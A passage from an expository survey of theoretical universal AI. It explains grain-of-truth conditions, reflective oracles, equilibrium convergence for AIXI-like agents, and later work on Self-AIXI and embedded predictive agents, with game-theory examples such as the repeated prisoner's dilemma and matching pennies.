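A Bayesian agent learns to predict the other agents if its prior gives positive probability to their actual policies. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is realizability applied to other agents. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if Bayes-optimal players of an infinitely repeated game have a grain of truth, their play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. The condition is hard to meet because the other players are Bayes-optimal too, so the class of policies covered by the prior needs to contain the policies that are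 optimal for beliefs about that same class.

A small class of policies can contain its own Bayes-optimal policies. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Leike and colleagues consider policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Once either player has defected, every policy in the class keeps defecting, so the best response is to defect too. A player therefore only has to choose when to defect first, if ever, and each choice corresponds to a policy in the class. The class thus contains a Bayes-optimal policy for any prior over its members.

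Adding one policy, tit-for-tat, breaks this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last action. Suppose a player has just defected against an opponent that is almost certainly playing tit-for-tat. With γ = 0.9, cooperating from now on is worth 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, while mutual defection is worth 1. The player should return to cooperation, but none of the original policies ever does, and tit-for-tat does so only after its opponent has cooperated.

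*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing policies to the class would never end. Adding the first player's optimal policy changes the second player's beliefs, and therefore the second player's optimal policy. Adding that policy changes the first player's beliefs, and so on. The class has to be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the optimal policies for beliefs about itself.

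AIXI's class is not such a fixed point. As Ng and colleagues note, AIXI is not computable, so a mixture over other AIXI agents falls outside its class of computable models. An AIXI agent that meets another one therefore loses the guarantee that its predictions will become accurate.

### How reflective oracles solve it

If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015 to avoid this infinite regress. A program can query the oracle about any program, including itself, and get an answer without running it.

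A query (T, x, p) asks whether the program T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. T can use random bits and may itself query the oracle. In the definition used by Leike and colleagues, an oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.

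In all other cases the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. This freedom avoids a paradox. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, T would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers by a fair coin flip, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither condition applies. Any other probability leads to a contradiction, so every reflective oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/2 in this case.

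The oracle also handles programs that may never produce an output. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5. It is free to choose its answers for p between 0.3 and 0.5, and these determine how the remaining 0.2 is divided between the two outputs. A program can find the resulting probabilities, which sum to 1, by asking the oracle about many values of p.

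Leike and colleagues use these completed probabilities to define a class of environments, one for each program with access to the same oracle. They then show that a program with access to this oracle can also compute the optimal policy for a mixture over the class.

1. A program with the oracle can compute the mixture over all environments in the class, so the mixture is itself in the class.
2. It can compute the optimal value of each action to any precision, since discounting limits the effect of distant rewards.
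3. It can then choose between two actions α and β by asking the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (V*(h, α) − V*(h, β) + 1)/2. With p = 1/2, the answer is 1 if α is better and 0 if β is better.

At the unready lever with γ = 0.9, for example, waiting is worth 0.379 and pressing 0.351. With waiting as α, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.514, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent waits. Numerical approximation would be enough here, but it could run forever in a tie because it can never establish that two values are exactly equal. The oracle always answers. In a tie its answer may be random, but both actions are then optimal. The resulting policy may therefore be stochastic. Optimal deterministic policies also exist, but programs with the oracle typically can't compute them.

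The class also includes environments that contain such agents. Leike concludes in his thesis that a Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth even when the environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but at least one such oracle is computable in the limit. Leike and colleagues prove this with a search. At stage k, the search records answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 2^(−k), and runs the programs in those queries for k steps to check for contradictions. If it can't extend the answers consistently to the next stage, it goes back and tries different answers. There are finitely many options at each stage, and a consistent infinite path exists, so the recorded answers eventually converge. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better computability result than anyone has shown for AIXI.

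### When the players converge

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players know the game and each other's policies, there are policies that are optimal against each other after every history, including histories that never occur. These policies form a Nash equilibrium, and programs with the oracle can compute them.

Players who have to learn the game may fail to reach an equilibrium, even with a grain of truth. Suppose that in matching pennies the first player repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Both players can keep to these patterns if they have dogmatic priors, under which any deviation probably leads to reward 0 forever. Yet either could win every round against the other's pattern, the first by always showing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

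Thompson sampling avoids this because it explores enough. If every player uses it over the oracle class, then for every ε > 0 the probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best response tends to 1. The players still don't learn what would happen after histories they never reach, so this equilibrium is weaker than the one for players with full knowledge.

### What the 2025 follow-up adds

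Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The new paper extends the construction from two actions to any finite sets of actions and percepts, and corrects several points in the earlier one. The earlier paper had claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to the oracle class, but hadn't constructed the class of policies that the theorem requires. It had also claimed, incorrectly, that all players must know that the others are Bayesian.

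Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy ζ that belongs to the class. For each policy in the class, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the policy gives it. A player who models each opponent with ζ therefore has a grain of truth, as long as the opponents follow policies in the class. The best response to ζ is also in the class. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, Bayesian players of a known repeated game then approach equilibrium play without added exploration. In matching pennies with γ close to 0, they end up showing heads and tails about equally often.

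For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues require the prior weights used in Thompson sampling to sum to 1. Otherwise the agent may fail to draw an environment and so have no policy to follow.

These theorems seem to conflict with earlier impossibility results. John Nachbar proved that for games like matching pennies, no class of policies can have all of the following properties:

- Players learn to predict each other.
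- The class is closed under simple changes, such as renaming actions.
- For every stochastic policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class always picks actions to which the stochastic one gives more than a fixed minimum probability.
- Every player has a nearly best response in the class.

The oracle class lacks the third property. It contains a policy that, in cycle t, queries the oracle for the action the t-th program would take and then takes a different one. Every deterministic policy in the class corresponds to some program on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that this policy would never take in that cycle.

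Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result by adding a small random number to each payoff. Rational players randomise only when two actions are exactly equally good, which has probability 0 when payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, players who don't randomise either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it can't include arbitrary real payoffs, and that the oracle can complete programs in a way that makes the values exactly equal. Both results can be true because computable payoffs have probability 0 under a continuous distribution. But the convergence still depends heavily on exact ties.

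A more serious objection is that all players must share one oracle. In the example where T leaves a probability of 0.2 unassigned, one oracle may raise the probability of output 1 to 0.5 while another leaves it at 0.3, so players with different oracles could disagree about the same program. A shared oracle settles such questions for everyone, which assumes part of the coordination that the theory was meant to explain. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players, but suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, parts of a single mind, or an agent that predicts itself.

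### Agents as part of the environment's computation

Reflective oracles let agents reason about each other, but each agent still has a policy that nothing can alter. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and proposed several degrees of embedding, under the name *space-time embedded intelligence*. In the most extreme, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The environment's rules determine what those bits do and how they change, so the agent has no separate policy. Damage, copying and limits on time and memory are all part of the machine's ordinary computation.

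The proposal is a way to define and measure intelligence for such agents, and has no convergence theorem like those for Bayesian agents. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embedding, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. If the environment can do anything to the agent at any time, the model implies little about how to build the agent.

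### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces this search with a prediction of its own behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies, which it updates on its own past actions. In each cycle, it takes the action with the highest value under ξ, assuming that its later actions will follow ζ.

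Suppose such an agent knows the lever, has γ = 0.9 and is almost certain that it will press in every later cycle, whatever it does now. Pressing the unready lever is then worth 0.1. Waiting is worth 0.9 · (0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.1) = 0.153, because the next press has a good chance of success, so the agent waits. In the next cycle, pressing the ready lever is worth 0.17 and waiting is worth 0.153, so it presses. The agent ends up alternating, which is the best policy, even though it looks only one action ahead and expected to press every time. If ζ includes the alternating policy, the agent gradually learns to predict its own alternation, and its estimate of the value of waiting at the unready lever rises towards the true 0.379.

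Catt and colleagues report a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and inherits several of its optimality properties, but Wyeth and colleagues find gaps in it. The proof assumes that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, but the paper doesn't construct a class for which this is true. This is the grain of truth problem for a single agent, and the oracle class solves it. The proof also relies on a condition on how the agent behaves after histories it doesn't reach, which hasn't been proven for any combination of policy and environment classes. Wyeth and colleagues also correct the original formula for the value of an action, which didn't update the policy mixture on the action being considered.

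*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* interprets one term in the theory of Self-AIXI as a measure of empowerment, which is roughly the influence an agent's actions have on its later observations. The paper treats this term as a drive to explore. Self-AIXI is still partly dualistic. It is uncertain about its own policy, but Wyeth and Hutter note that it assumes the policy and the environment are independent, so learning about one gives it no information about the other.

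### Predicting a universe that contains the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this independence. Its hypotheses are *universes*, each a joint distribution over the agent's actions and percepts. The agent keeps a mixture over universes, so its own actions can be evidence about its environment, as they are for joint AIXI. The paper treats this as an advantage when agents resemble each other, for instance because they are copies of the same model or have learned similar solutions to the same task.

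Take one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Suppose the agent believes with probability s that the other player is a copy that will make the same choice. Otherwise the other player cooperates with probability 1/2, independently. Conditioning on its own choice, the agent expects

3s + 1.5 · (1 − s) from cooperating and s + 3 · (1 − s) from defecting

Cooperating is better if s is above 3/7 (about 0.43). An agent with an ordinary subjective environment holds the other player's behaviour fixed when comparing its own actions, so it defects whatever s is. Two identical agents of this kind get 1 each, while two that condition on their own choices can get 3 each.

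The belief in similar agents can come from the prior itself. The paper's universal prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The paper proves that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

The agents also need a grain of truth for whole universes, including those that contain other agents using the same method. To provide this, the paper introduces the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a prediction model that can consistently predict universes whose agents use that same model. The paper proves that the model exists and offers it as an alternative to reflective oracles. With a grain of truth, the agents converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response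 to that agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Under further conditions, they also approach an *embedded equilibrium*, in which these beliefs match the actual similarities between agents.

The weaker result allows an agent to be wrong about actions it never takes. An agent that always cooperates because it thinks its own defection would be a sign that others defect gets no evidence about what would happen if it defected. Its belief about defection may therefore be wrong even if it is right about everything that does happen. The same is true of an agent that always presses the ordinary lever because it thinks that lever is the dull one.

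There is also an older dispute about whether an agent should condition on its own choice. The paper argues that doing so is rational for an embedded agent. Everitt and colleagues' toxoplasmosis problem remains a counterexample for anyone who judges a decision theory by its results, because in that problem the same reasoning makes the agent give up a harmless pleasure for no benefit.

Several of these proposals still assume unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main limitation of the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles. An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need a faster or better program, so the model doesn't show how a real agent would improve its own program.
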